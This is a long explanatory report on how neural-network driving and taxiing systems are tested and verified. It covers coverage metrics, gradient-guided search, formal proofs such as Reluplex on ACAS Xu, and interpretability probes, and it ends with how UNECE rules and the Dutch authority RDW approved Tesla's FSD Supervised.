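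A better argument for using coverage is that it may lead testers to different faults. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided tests with tests that follow gradients towards an error. The gradient-based tests uncovered more defects and did more to make the networks robust. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) also found gradient-based tests more effective, but retraining networks on gradient-based examples didn't repair the defects that coverage-guided tests had uncovered. A tester who used only gradients might therefore miss some faults.

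*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, by Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, likewise recommends combining measures that depend on the network's structure with ones that don't. It notes that structural measures can take a lot of resources because developers retrain networks so often.

Testers could also use coverage to decide when to stop, but full neuron coverage can be too easy to reach. Starting with 12 pictures, DeepXplore covered every neuron it considered in each driving network in about 10 to 12 seconds. It left out the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate. In DAVE-2, Bojarski and colleagues designed these layers to act as the steering controller.

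Yuan and colleagues tried to improve the measure in 2023 with Neural Coverage, which has no threshold and takes account of how neurons vary together. For a single neuron, it is the variance of its outputs. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues show in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (2026) that this value can fall when a tester adds tests. For example, outputs of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100, but adding outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

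Yuan and colleagues proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but Kim and colleagues point out that the result then depends on the order of the tests. The final value is 62.5 if the tester runs the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 first, and 100 if they come last. Neural Coverage also has no maximum, so it can't serve as a percentage or a natural stopping point. Two of these critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped introduce surprise adequacy, so the doubts also come from inside the field.

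In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 89 papers. They say the methods are based on the assumption that more coverage makes errors easier to find, and they list the relationship between coverage and the goals of testing among the open problems. They also call for standard evaluations and more attention to practical use. Eight years after DeepXplore, researchers had many ways to measure coverage but hadn't settled whether raising it helps testers find errors.

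### Following gradients through a closed loop

The case for using gradients is stronger, because they show how to move towards a failure. In a closed loop, let sₜ be the state of the car at step t, such as its position and speed. Let π be the network that chooses an action, and let f describe how the car moves, so that

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ)).

A small change in the state at one step then changes the next state by the factor

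dsₜ₊₁/dsₜ = ∂f/∂s + ∂f/∂π × dπ/ds.

Multiplying these factors over many steps shows how an early change affects the rest of the drive. The tester can compute dπ/ds from the network's weights, but a black-box test doesn't provide it.

Suppose a tester can set the strength of the side wind at each of 100 time steps and wants to know how each gust affects the safety margin. A black-box tester could run one simulation without changes and then 100 more, each with a different gust made slightly stronger. With gradients, the tester can run one simulation and work backwards through it to get all 100 effects, which typically takes as much computation as a few simulations.

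Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2019), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Components*, used gradients to search for inputs that made a closed-loop control system violate a requirement on the whole system. Combined with random search, their method did better than simulated annealing, the black-box method that Fainekos and others used in Sim-ATAV. Random search helps because a gradient search can get stuck at the nearby input that comes closest to violating the requirement when the failures are somewhere else.

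Internal access also helped Stocco and colleagues, who needed it to calculate their attacks on the model car and to choose which simulated tests to repeat on the physical one. Choosing tests is more relevant to normal testing, because ordinary weather or traffic wouldn't produce the attacks' pixel patterns. The attacks are therefore better evidence about deliberate tampering than about everyday driving.

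Gradients are harder to use with a real vehicle because nobody has an exact formula for how the tyres, the road and the camera respond. An engineer can calculate how each pixel affects the steering, but not exactly how the steering affects the next camera image.

Many simulators have a similar problem because their code contains sudden switches. A van either hides a pedestrian or doesn't, and two cars either touch or don't. The driving software can contain switches too. LAV, the system that stopped for a red truck, brakes when its estimated probability exceeds 0.1. Raising the estimate from 0.02 to 0.09 doesn't change the braking, so the gradient is zero and can't guide the search.

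Even when every step has a gradient, the product of those gradients over a long drive can be useless. If a lane keeper corrects a tenth of its error at each step, only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, of a change in the starting position remains after 100 steps. If the error grows by a tenth at each step instead, the change becomes almost 14,000 times as large, and the gradient is reliable only for extremely small changes in the starting position.

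Testers can train a smooth model to imitate the simulator and use its gradients, but the search may then find failures that don't occur in the simulator itself. They can also estimate the gradients from extra simulator runs, but the search then needs many runs, as black-box search does.

The table compares the main approaches. The numbers of faults aren't directly comparable, because each group of researchers defined a fault differently.

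| Approach | Access needed | Faults found | Cost | Evidence at system level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | White-box, with at least two similar networks | 1,720 to 1,930 disagreements for each driving network | About a second per disagreement on a laptop | None |
| DeepTest | Grey-box | 6,339 errors in three networks, including 820 from guided search | Running the network on every altered picture | None |
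| Geometric diversity | Pictures only | Correlation of 0.25 to 0.39 with the number of faults | No runs of the tested network | None |
| Gradient-guided search of a closed loop | Gradients of the network and the system it controls | Better results than simulated annealing when combined with random search | Few runs per gradient, but a suitable model of the system | Yes, but not from real vehicles |
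| Black-box search with Sim-ATAV | Scenario parameters and the recorded drive | A failure after 58 simulations | About two hours | Yes, in simulation |

A fair test of coverage would run a coverage-guided search and a black-box search on the same simulated car, with the same computing time, and compare how many failures each finds. Reading the neurons can slow the simulation, as it did for Pham and colleagues, so a coverage-guided search might have to find more failures per run to match the black-box search's total.

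## Can proofs and interpretability supply what behavioural tests cannot?

A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists, however well the tests are chosen. Formal verification can provide such a proof for some networks by using the weights to calculate which outputs the network can produce over a whole range of inputs. Interpretability research also uses the weights, along with the neurons' outputs, to find out which information a network relies on.

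### A proof with two neurons

Take a lane keeper whose only input is x, the car's distance in metres to the right of the lane centre, between −1 and 1. It has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = max(0, 2x + 1), h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1),

and its steering angle in degrees is h₁ − h₂ − 1, where a positive number means left. Engineers call a neuron of this kind, which replaces negative sums with zero, a ReLU (rectified linear unit). The requirement is that the car never steers by more than 1.5° in either direction.

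A quick way to check this is to find the limits of each neuron separately. h₁ lies between 0 and 3, and h₂ between 0 and 1, so the angle lies between 0 − 1 − 1 = −2° and 3 − 0 − 1 = 2°. These limits are correct but too wide to prove the requirement. The upper limit combines h₁ = 3, which occurs only at x = 1, with h₂ = 0, which occurs only when x is 0.5 or less.

Splitting the problem into cases, according to whether each neuron is active or zero, gives exact limits on the network's output. In each case the network reduces to a straight-line formula, whose largest and smallest values are at the ends of its input range.

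| h₁ | h₂ | Positions | Steering angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | −1 to −0.5 | −1° |
| Active | Zero | −0.5 to 0.5 | 2x, so from −1° to 1° |
| Active | Active | 0.5 to 1 | (2x + 1) − (2x − 1) − 1 = 1° |
| Zero | Active | None, because x can't be below −0.5 and above 0.5 | – |

The angle therefore stays between −1° and 1° at every position in the range, which proves the requirement. A tester could try 1,000 positions and see nothing above 1°, but couldn't rule out a sharp swerve between two of them. Three added neurons can create such a swerve without changing the steering at any tested position.

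The number of cases can double with every neuron. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a practical tool has to avoid checking most of them.

### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues built such a tool and tried it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn to avoid another aircraft. ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speed of each aircraft. The network chooses between "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

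Earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If these were a random sample and none failed, the failure probability would be below one in 500,000 with 95% confidence. Guy Katz and colleagues wanted to show that certain mistakes were impossible.

The tool Reluplex looks for an input that breaks the required property. It writes the network as a set of linear equations and at first lets some neurons violate the rule that negative sums become zero. It then repairs the violations one by one with an extended version of the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear problems. If it has to repair the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron is active and one where its output is zero. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons often tightened the limits enough to determine which case applied to each of the others. If Reluplex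 finds values that satisfy every rule, they are a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists, which proves the property.

The researchers checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on up to 45. Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 ran out of time. Reluplex proved, for example, that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with another aircraft directly ahead. The completed checks took about ten days of computing.

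In one counterexample, a network's advice differed from the original table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the researchers expected retraining to fix it. The other 35 violated a single property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Only one of the 36 networks satisfied it. The networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advice, and the researchers report that this was later judged acceptable. Reluplex had found real violations, but people had to decide whether to change the networks or the property.

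The time a proof takes also depends on how wide a range of inputs it covers. In one test, researchers checked whether a network would give the same advice for all inputs within a distance δ of a chosen point. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 and 4 hours with δ = 0.1.

All these properties concern a single piece of advice. A proof that two aircraft stay apart when one follows the advice has to include how they move.

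### Proofs for a moving vehicle

A closed-loop proof starts with a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds. The verification tool calculates every action the network could output in those states and every state that could follow, then repeats this for the next step. It rounds each set outwards to avoid missing any reachable state. But the rounding accumulates, and if the set grows until it includes collisions that could never happen, the result is inconclusive.

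*Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) describes a test case involving a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. The controlled car travels at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind a slightly faster car, which then brakes at 2 m/s². A verification tool took about five minutes to prove that the gap would never fall below a safe distance during the next five seconds. The safe distance was defined as 10 metres plus the distance the controlled car covers in 1.4 seconds.

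The proof covers every starting state in the range, but the requirement is easy to meet. At 30 metres per second the safe distance is 52 metres. A car that kept its speed would also have passed, because the gap would never fall below about 63 metres. The proof therefore rules out a serious mistake, such as accelerating hard towards the car in front, but doesn't show that the network brakes when it needs to.

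This controller receives exact distances and speeds. A controller that uses a camera is much harder to verify, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values look like a road or a runway. A common test case is TaxiNet, a network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a runway. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), the network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering angle.

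*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to verify a small network for this task. The researchers trained a second network, the generator, to draw the picture that the camera would take from a given position and heading. The generator has two more inputs for other differences between pictures, such as where the dashes of the centreline appear. Joined together, the generator and controller form a network with four inputs, whereas the controller alone takes 128 pixels.

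The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they calculated the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated picture could cause. They then worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next from the equations

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + vΔt sin θₜ,

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (v/L)Δt tan φₜ,

where p is the distance from the centreline, θ the heading error, φ the steering angle, v the speed (5 metres per second), L the distance between the front and back wheels, and Δt the time step.

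An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error will provably stay on it. If the error is less than 10°, the aircraft will be near the centre within 16 seconds and remain there. For some starting positions near the edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards, the analysis could not rule out leaving the runway.

### What the runway proof leaves open

The guarantee holds only for pictures the generator can produce. Sydney Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 flight simulator pictures, all showing the same 200 metres of one runway, and left other weather and times of day for later work. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists two further simplifications. The pictures were reduced from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in grey, or from 216,000 numbers to 128, and a smaller network replaced the original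 generator.

The researchers measured how closely the generator could reproduce each of its training pictures. This check is useful but can't show what would happen with a kind of picture missing from the training data.

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a successful search for sequences of image disturbances that make a controller steer an aircraft off the taxiway. Sydney Katz and colleagues took their controller from this study. The search result is compatible with their proof because the proof doesn't cover images with such disturbances.

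Another assumption is the equations of motion, which describe an aircraft that rolls at constant speed, responds to steering without delay and never slips, and so leave out crosswinds and wet ground. The property, staying on the runway, only requires the aircraft to stay within 10 metres of the centreline, whereas Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was to stay within 1.5 metres.

A similar proof for a car would be even harder. Proving that the car always stops for pedestrians would require a mathematical description of every picture that contains a pedestrian. An image generator could approximate that description, but if its training data included nobody in a wheelchair, the proof might not cover wheelchair users. Tests using a set of pictures that left out wheelchair users would not cover them either.

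### Large networks, narrow questions

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit, and has to prove the property or find a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) list the same sizes for the networks in the table. The tools attempted to verify these networks but did not necessarily succeed.

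| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Runway controller joined to its generator | 203,000 | 4 |
| Classifier for the Tiny ImageNet pictures | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGG-16, a classifier for ordinary photographs | 138 million | About 150,000 |

VGG-16, the largest network, has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but the properties that the tools try to prove about it are much narrower. The ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of distances, directions and speeds. For VGG-16, the tools try to prove that a particular photograph keeps its label when one or more pixels change slightly, and such a proof doesn't extend to other photographs.

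Newer designs are also harder to verify. Vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and calculate how much weight to give each one, are common in driving models. The two in the competition have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible, and they classify about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

DAVE-2, with its 250,000 weights, would fit well within this range of sizes, but it dates from 2016. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, describe a planner they call lightweight. It takes a 512 × 512-pixel colour picture, or 786,432 numbers, about 6,000 times as many as in the runway proof. It also receives the car's route and last four seconds of motion. Models that write text as well as drive, such as Alpamayo-R1, are built on much larger networks.

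Current tools might be able to prove that a planner's path barely changes when a single image changes slightly. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* points out that this robustness doesn't establish closed-loop safety, and it calls closed-loop proofs intractable for large images and complex surroundings. The runway proof succeeded by greatly simplifying both the images and the surroundings, and the version in the 2026 competition still has only four inputs.

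The tools can also be wrong. Verification methods usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Reluplex rounds to save time, and Guy Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on the rounding error don't guarantee a correct answer. Ladner and colleagues report that a counterexample very close to the limit can be valid or invalid depending on the software that runs the network.

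Programming errors are another risk. Two people wrote Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition, using the AI coding tool Claude Code for two months. Faster development may lead to better tools, but a tool with a bug could "prove" something false. The competition discourages such errors by deducting 150 points for a wrong answer and awarding 10 for a right one.

### Maps of what the network looks at

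Interpretability doesn't require anyone to define the correct behaviour in advance. Zhang and Li called it a crucial need for industry in safety-critical applications. The most familiar tools are maps laid over the camera image, including saliency maps and attention maps. Attention maps show how much weight a transformer gave to each part of the image. Both kinds show where the important information was, but not how the network interpreted it. If a map highlights a pedestrian, the network may have recognised a person or reacted to a dark shape on the road.

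Some maps also mislead about where the information was. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) studied GTRS and iPAD, two end-to-end planners that score many possible paths and pick the best. They used relevance maps, a kind of saliency map that traces a score back through the layers to the pixels. In GTRS, the way the image layers overlap tends to produce strong highlights in the middle of the picture, which can hide the real signal. This error is easy to miss because the car in front often appears there, so the map looks reasonable.

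Motzkus and Bernhard add that a map can't properly display a response to the weather, the lighting or the layout of the whole scene. It may also highlight pixels when the network is really responding to the car's speed. They base this on experience with their own maps and don't measure how often these problems occur.

### Reading concepts from the activations

A probe tests whether a network's internal signals contain a particular piece of information. To look for the car's speed, researchers record the outputs a₁ to aₙ of n neurons on many drives and fit a simple formula such as

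estimated speed = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + c.

If the probe also predicts speed on new drives, the neurons carry information about speed. The new drives must be separate recordings, because neighbouring pictures from one drive are so similar that the probe could succeed by memorising the scene. Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information when it plans a path.

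A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train another network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the neurons' outputs as a combination of features, only some of which are active at a time. A person then names each feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most, much as engineers name groups of pictures that a network got wrong.

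Autoencoders do not reproduce the original signals perfectly. When Motzkus and Bernhard replaced the signals in GTRS with the outputs of different autoencoders, the planner's driving score ranged from 0.08 to 0.55. If an autoencoder lowers the score a lot, its features describe a planner that no longer drives like the original.

Gagvani and colleagues used the same technique on their lightweight planner and found four groups of features that tend to be active together. The most active group correctly indicated whether the car's route went left, right or straight on in 98.3% of scenes. Because the route is one of the planner's inputs, this result shows only that the planner retains the instruction, and doesn't establish that it represents the junction itself.

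To find out how much the picture mattered, the researchers combined 9,000 pictures with different routes and past movements. The picture, alone or in combination with the other inputs, accounted for about a third of the variation in the features. The route and past movement alone accounted for the rest. The exact split depends on which combinations the researchers chose, but the features reflect more than the scene in front of the car.

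### Changing a feature to see what happens

An intervention provides stronger evidence than a probe. Researchers change one feature, leave everything else alone and compare the outputs. Motzkus and Bernhard set a feature to its average value and calculated

effect of feature i = average of |f(z) − f(z with zᵢ replaced by its average)|,

where z is the list of features and f is one of the scores that GTRS gives a path. GTRS has separate scores for such things as avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and obeying traffic lights.

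In experiments, features that respond to a car ahead affected the traffic-light score as well as the collision scores. Motzkus and Bernhard interpret this as a sign that GTRS learned to associate a car close ahead with a traffic light, because such a car is often in a queue at a junction.

This finding suggests a behavioural test that testers might not otherwise think of, in which the car ahead drives through a red light. If GTRS relies too heavily on that car, it may follow. The intervention alone can't show whether it would, because changing one score doesn't always change which path GTRS selects.

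Motzkus and Bernhard also report that switching off features linked to errors improved driving scores, including those for collisions and traffic lights, without retraining. If this works in a closed loop, engineers could repair some faults without collecting new data. But a feature that causes an error in one scene may be useful in another, so engineers would still have to repeat the behavioural tests.

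Gagvani and colleagues compared what a feature responds to with how it affects planned braking. They first edited camera pictures, for example by turning a green light red or adding a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded which features changed. They then strengthened those features one at a time on unedited pictures and measured the change in planned braking. If a feature stands for "red light" and controls braking, it should change when the light is edited to red, and strengthening it should also change the planned braking.

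The direction matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so one change accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other (0.172² ≈ 0.03). Gagvani and colleagues concede that some features that respond to the picture don't translate cleanly into braking. Their evidence shows that individual features can change the planned path, but an engineer who finds a feature that responds to red lights can't assume that strengthening it will make the car brake.

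| Finding | Planner | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of features match the route in 98.3% of scenes | Gagvani and colleagues' planner | Correlation with one of the planner's own inputs |
| "Car ahead" features change the traffic-light score | GTRS | Causal effect on an internal score |
| Removing the rear camera leaves the features unchanged | iPAD | No causal effect on the features in the recorded scenes |
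| Turning a green light red changes the planned path to a stop | Gagvani and colleagues' planner | Causal effect of the picture, shown in one example |
| Strengthening a feature changes braking in the expected direction in 61% of cases | Gagvani and colleagues' planner | Causal effect on the planned path, but hard to predict |

A black-box tester could have made the traffic-light edit, since it only requires changing the image and checking the new path, but the experiments on individual features need internal access. Gagvani and colleagues also mention work by Swann and colleagues, who changed the movements of robot-manipulation models by altering single features. None of the driving results in the table comes from a closed-loop test, so it is unclear whether these effects would grow or disappear as a car drives on.

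### Predicting a failure while the car is driving

A car could also avoid some accidents without a proof or an explanation if a second program warned it early enough to slow down or stop. These warning programs differ in the access they need to the driving system.

SelfOracle needs only the driving system's inputs. It uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it. Unfamiliar input usually leads to a poor reconstruction, which serves as a warning. But the driving network may drive well in an unfamiliar scene or fail in a familiar one, and SelfOracle can't detect either case.

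ThirdEye and uncertainty estimates use the driving network itself, so they can react to that network's particular weaknesses. ThirdEye checks for unusual attention maps, which makes it vulnerable to the problems with maps described above. Uncertainty estimates made by switching off random neurons can miss a mistake the network makes consistently, because the steering angle may hardly vary from one run to the next.

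| Predictor | What it uses | Access |
|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | The inputs | Black-box |
| Foresee | Positions, speeds and directions of the car and other road users | Black-box |
| Uncertainty from switching off neurons | Repeated steering angles from altered copies of the network | White-box |
| ThirdEye | Attention maps | White-box |

Foresee, the tool that turns near misses into collisions, uses its predictions to choose which moments of a safe simulated drive to alter. Naziri and colleagues found that it exposed 38% more failures than the same procedure using SelfOracle to choose the moments, and 129% more than choosing them at random. That means SelfOracle exposed about 66% more failures than random choice, so even a predictor with no access to the driving network's internals provides useful information. Foresee did better partly because a simulator supplies the exact movements of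 every road user, which a car on the road would have to estimate with its own sensors.

In Stocco and colleagues' experiment with the model car, flagging the more uncertain half of the laps completed in simulation would have caught 21 of the physical car's 25 failures, a detection rate of 84%. It would also have flagged 22 of the 61 laps in which neither car failed, a false-alarm rate of 36%. These rates can't be compared with Foresee's results, because the vehicles, the failures and the purpose of the predictions differed.

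A false-alarm rate of 36% is acceptable when an alarm only means repeating a test on a toy car. On the road, failures are much rarer. If a car were about to fail in one of every 10,000 situations, a predictor with the same two rates would raise about 4,300 false alarms for every real one. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 120. A car that braked hard each time would endanger the traffic behind it. Uber added the one-second pause before emergency braking because it feared false alarms.

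## How do regulators use black-box tests when they approve a system?

Regulators must approve or reject driving systems even though nobody can yet prove that a large driving network is safe or fully explain what it does. They rely mainly on black-box tests of the vehicle, but also check how the manufacturer works and what happens once customers are using the system.

### Five sources of evidence

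The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts WP.29, a forum in which governments agree on common vehicle rules. In June 2026 the forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which do all of the driving. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and in real traffic. They must also have a safety management system, write a safety case, and monitor and report on their vehicles after deployment.

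A safety management system is a company's set of procedures for finding hazards, dealing with them and controlling changes. An authority audits it together with the safety case.

| Part | What it is meant to catch | What the authority needs |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Hazards that nobody analysed, and careless handling of changes | Documents and interviews with staff |
| Simulation | Failures in rare or dangerous combinations of conditions | Simulation results, and evidence that the simulator is realistic |
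| Track tests | Failures in staged emergencies, and errors in the simulator | The vehicle |
| Road tests | Trouble with traffic that nobody scripted | The vehicle and a safe way to supervise it |
| Monitoring in service | Rare failures, and faults that arrive with an update | Reports and recorded data from the manufacturer |

An authority can do all of this without reading the network's weights. The audit gives it the most access to the company, but covers people and procedures more than the network. An auditor can check whether a developer compares its test scenarios with events on the road, as Waymo did, but can't tell from this whether the network has a fault in situations the scenarios leave out.

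The rules also leave the test oracle, the criterion for passing a test, partly to the manufacturer. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says the manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the draft sets no single performance figure that every system must reach. The lack of a fixed figure suits a technology that changes quickly and lets the same rules cover hand-written software and neural networks. But two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is reasonable.

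According to UNECE's record of the March session, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, pointed out to the forum how much the drafts rely on the safety management system. This reliance makes the audit of that system especially important, although the audit is the check least directly linked to the car's behaviour. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

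### Which rules apply to which system

The forum adopted two texts with similar aims because countries belong to two different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Its scope includes cars, buses and lorries (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The other text, a global technical regulation, contains the technical requirements but no approval procedure. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the agreement behind this second text.

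ERTICO, a European transport-technology organisation, reported in *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) that the rules would take effect in late July 2026. That date is doubtful for UN Regulation No. 185, because governments normally have six months to object to a new regulation, so early 2027 is more likely.

Two older regulations remain important, and the Council of the EU listed both among those that the forum was due to amend in June.

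| UN Regulation | Systems it covers | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| No. 157 | Automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads | The system, until it asks the driver to take over |
| No. 171 | Driver control assistance, which can steer, brake and accelerate | The driver, all the time |
| No. 185 | Automated driving systems in general, including those with no driver to fall back on | The system |

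A test has to show different things depending on the entry in the last column. Under No. 157 or No. 185, the system must be safe while nobody is watching. Under No. 171, the authority assesses a driver and a system together, so it has to consider whether the driver will notice a mistake in time. Tesla's supervised software belongs in this group, despite its original name, Full Self-Driving.

### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

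In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and their components. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks vehicles already on the road.

If NHTSA suspects a defect, it opens an investigation, which can lead to a recall. In April 2026 it was conducting two investigations into the American version of Tesla's software, according to *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels. One concerned whether the software detects when glare or another problem degrades its camera images, and whether it warns the driver properly. The other concerned traffic violations such as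 driving through red lights.

An authority that tests a system before approval has only test drives to go on, and may miss a fault that appears once in ten million kilometres. After sale, customers' cars soon cover that distance, while the customers and the people around them bear the risk. But an investigator who starts from a known failure can ask precise questions and later check whether a recall worked, as NHTSA is doing with Waymo's school-bus violations.

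The US federal government still does not require approval before sale. ERTICO lists the United States among the supporters of the new UN framework, but that support does not make the framework American law. A country that votes for a global technical regulation must start its own adoption procedure, but may decide not to adopt it. The regulation contains no approval procedure, so the United States could adopt its requirements and keep self-certification.

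### How the Netherlands approved Tesla's software

On 10 April 2026, RDW gave Tesla's FSD Supervised its first European approval. The software steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways and city streets, and Tesla says it was trained on billions of kilometres of real driving.

The driver remains responsible throughout. Drivers may take their hands off the steering wheel but must be ready to take it again at once, and sensors check whether their eyes are on the road. If the driver stops paying attention, the car gives warnings and can temporarily lock the system. The Next Web (2026) also reports that drivers must pass a quiz before first using the system, and that the car should come to a controlled stop if they ignore every warning.

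RDW applied UN Regulation No. 171 where it could and used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law for the rest. According to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*, Article 39 lets a member state make an exception for technology that has no harmonised rules yet. The manufacturer must show that the exception is at least as safe as the rules it replaces. The approval was valid only in the Netherlands at first, although other member states could choose to recognise it. Ford had already used Article 39 for a system that allows hands-free driving on motorways.

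Tesla started the process with a letter in November 2024, and the assessment took about 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* gives the fullest account of the assessment. RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs with its own equipment and spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads. The tests included busy city traffic, many types of road and extreme weather.

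RDW also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres that cars with FSD Supervised had driven in Europe with data from recent Teslas without the software. Its staff checked whether Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. The explanation does not describe any inspection of the neural networks.

| Evidence | Who produced it | What the public knows |
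|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 test runs | RDW | The total and the general conditions |
| 1.8 million km with FSD Supervised | Mainly Tesla, with checks by RDW | The distance and the comparison group |
| 4,500 track tests | Tesla | The total |
| Documents on more than 400 requirements | Tesla | The number of requirements |
| 24 million km in the two months after approval | Dutch customers | The distance, and RDW's statement that there were no "relevant incidents" |

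The figure for documents comes from Electrek (2026), which also reports 13,000 rides with customers. Those rides may have helped Tesla learn what customers thought of the software, but positive reactions from customers are weak evidence about rare crashes.

### What the distances can show

Even 1.8 million kilometres without a crash would have been less than the 2.6 million (1.6 million miles) that Kalra and Paddock's formula requires for reported crashes. RDW may have compared something more frequent, such as hard braking or lane departures. It hasn't published which measures it used or how the two groups of cars scored.

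RDW's choice of comparison was sensible, because recent Teslas without the software have much the same brakes, crash protection and emergency systems as those with it. But RDW doesn't say who was driving, so the drivers may have differed. If trained test drivers supervised the software while ordinary owners drove the other cars, part of any advantage would be due to the drivers.

The distance after approval is more informative. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres with FSD Supervised. (The news site EVXL, in *Dutch Minister Backs RDW On Tesla FSD* (2026), saw a conflict with Tesla's figure of 15 million miles, but the two distances are the same.) A fault that appears on average once in 10 million kilometres would have had a 16% chance of appearing in the 1.8 million kilometres of test data:

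1 − e^(−1.8/10) ≈ 0.16.

The fault has about a 91% chance of appearing in 24 million kilometres. Driving by customers can therefore reveal faults that the approval tests were likely to miss, if somebody records them. RDW has made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly.

The 24 million kilometres are only about a twentieth of the distance that Kalra and Paddock's formula requires without a death. The record also measures the driver and the software together, as EVXL points out, and RDW hasn't published how often drivers had to step in.

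ETSC asked RDW how quickly drivers react after driving with their hands off the wheel, whether the car notices a phone in the driver's hand, and how RDW had assessed overconfidence that builds up over weeks or months. Test runs with an alert tester can't measure such overconfidence. The NTSB had concluded that overreliance on driver assistance contributed to two fatal crashes.

ETSC doubted RDW's broader claim that correct use of the system makes roads safer. In its letter, ETSC cited research by American insurers that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Emergency braking and lane-departure prevention, which new European cars must have, already provide much of the benefit. The insurers did not study the European version of FSD Supervised, so their research can't show that RDW is wrong, but it is a good reason to ask for the evidence behind RDW's claim.

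In April, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict monitoring of the driver. In June it weakened this to "at least as safe", which is closer to what Article 39 requires and much easier to support with this amount of driving.

### The dispute over Tesla's statistics

On 15 June 2026, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW and the Swedish authorities its own published safety statistics. Tesla had claimed that its system was up to ten times safer than human drivers and could have saved 32,000 lives. Reuters consulted 11 traffic-safety researchers, and ten called the statistics misleading marketing rather than a serious study, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*.

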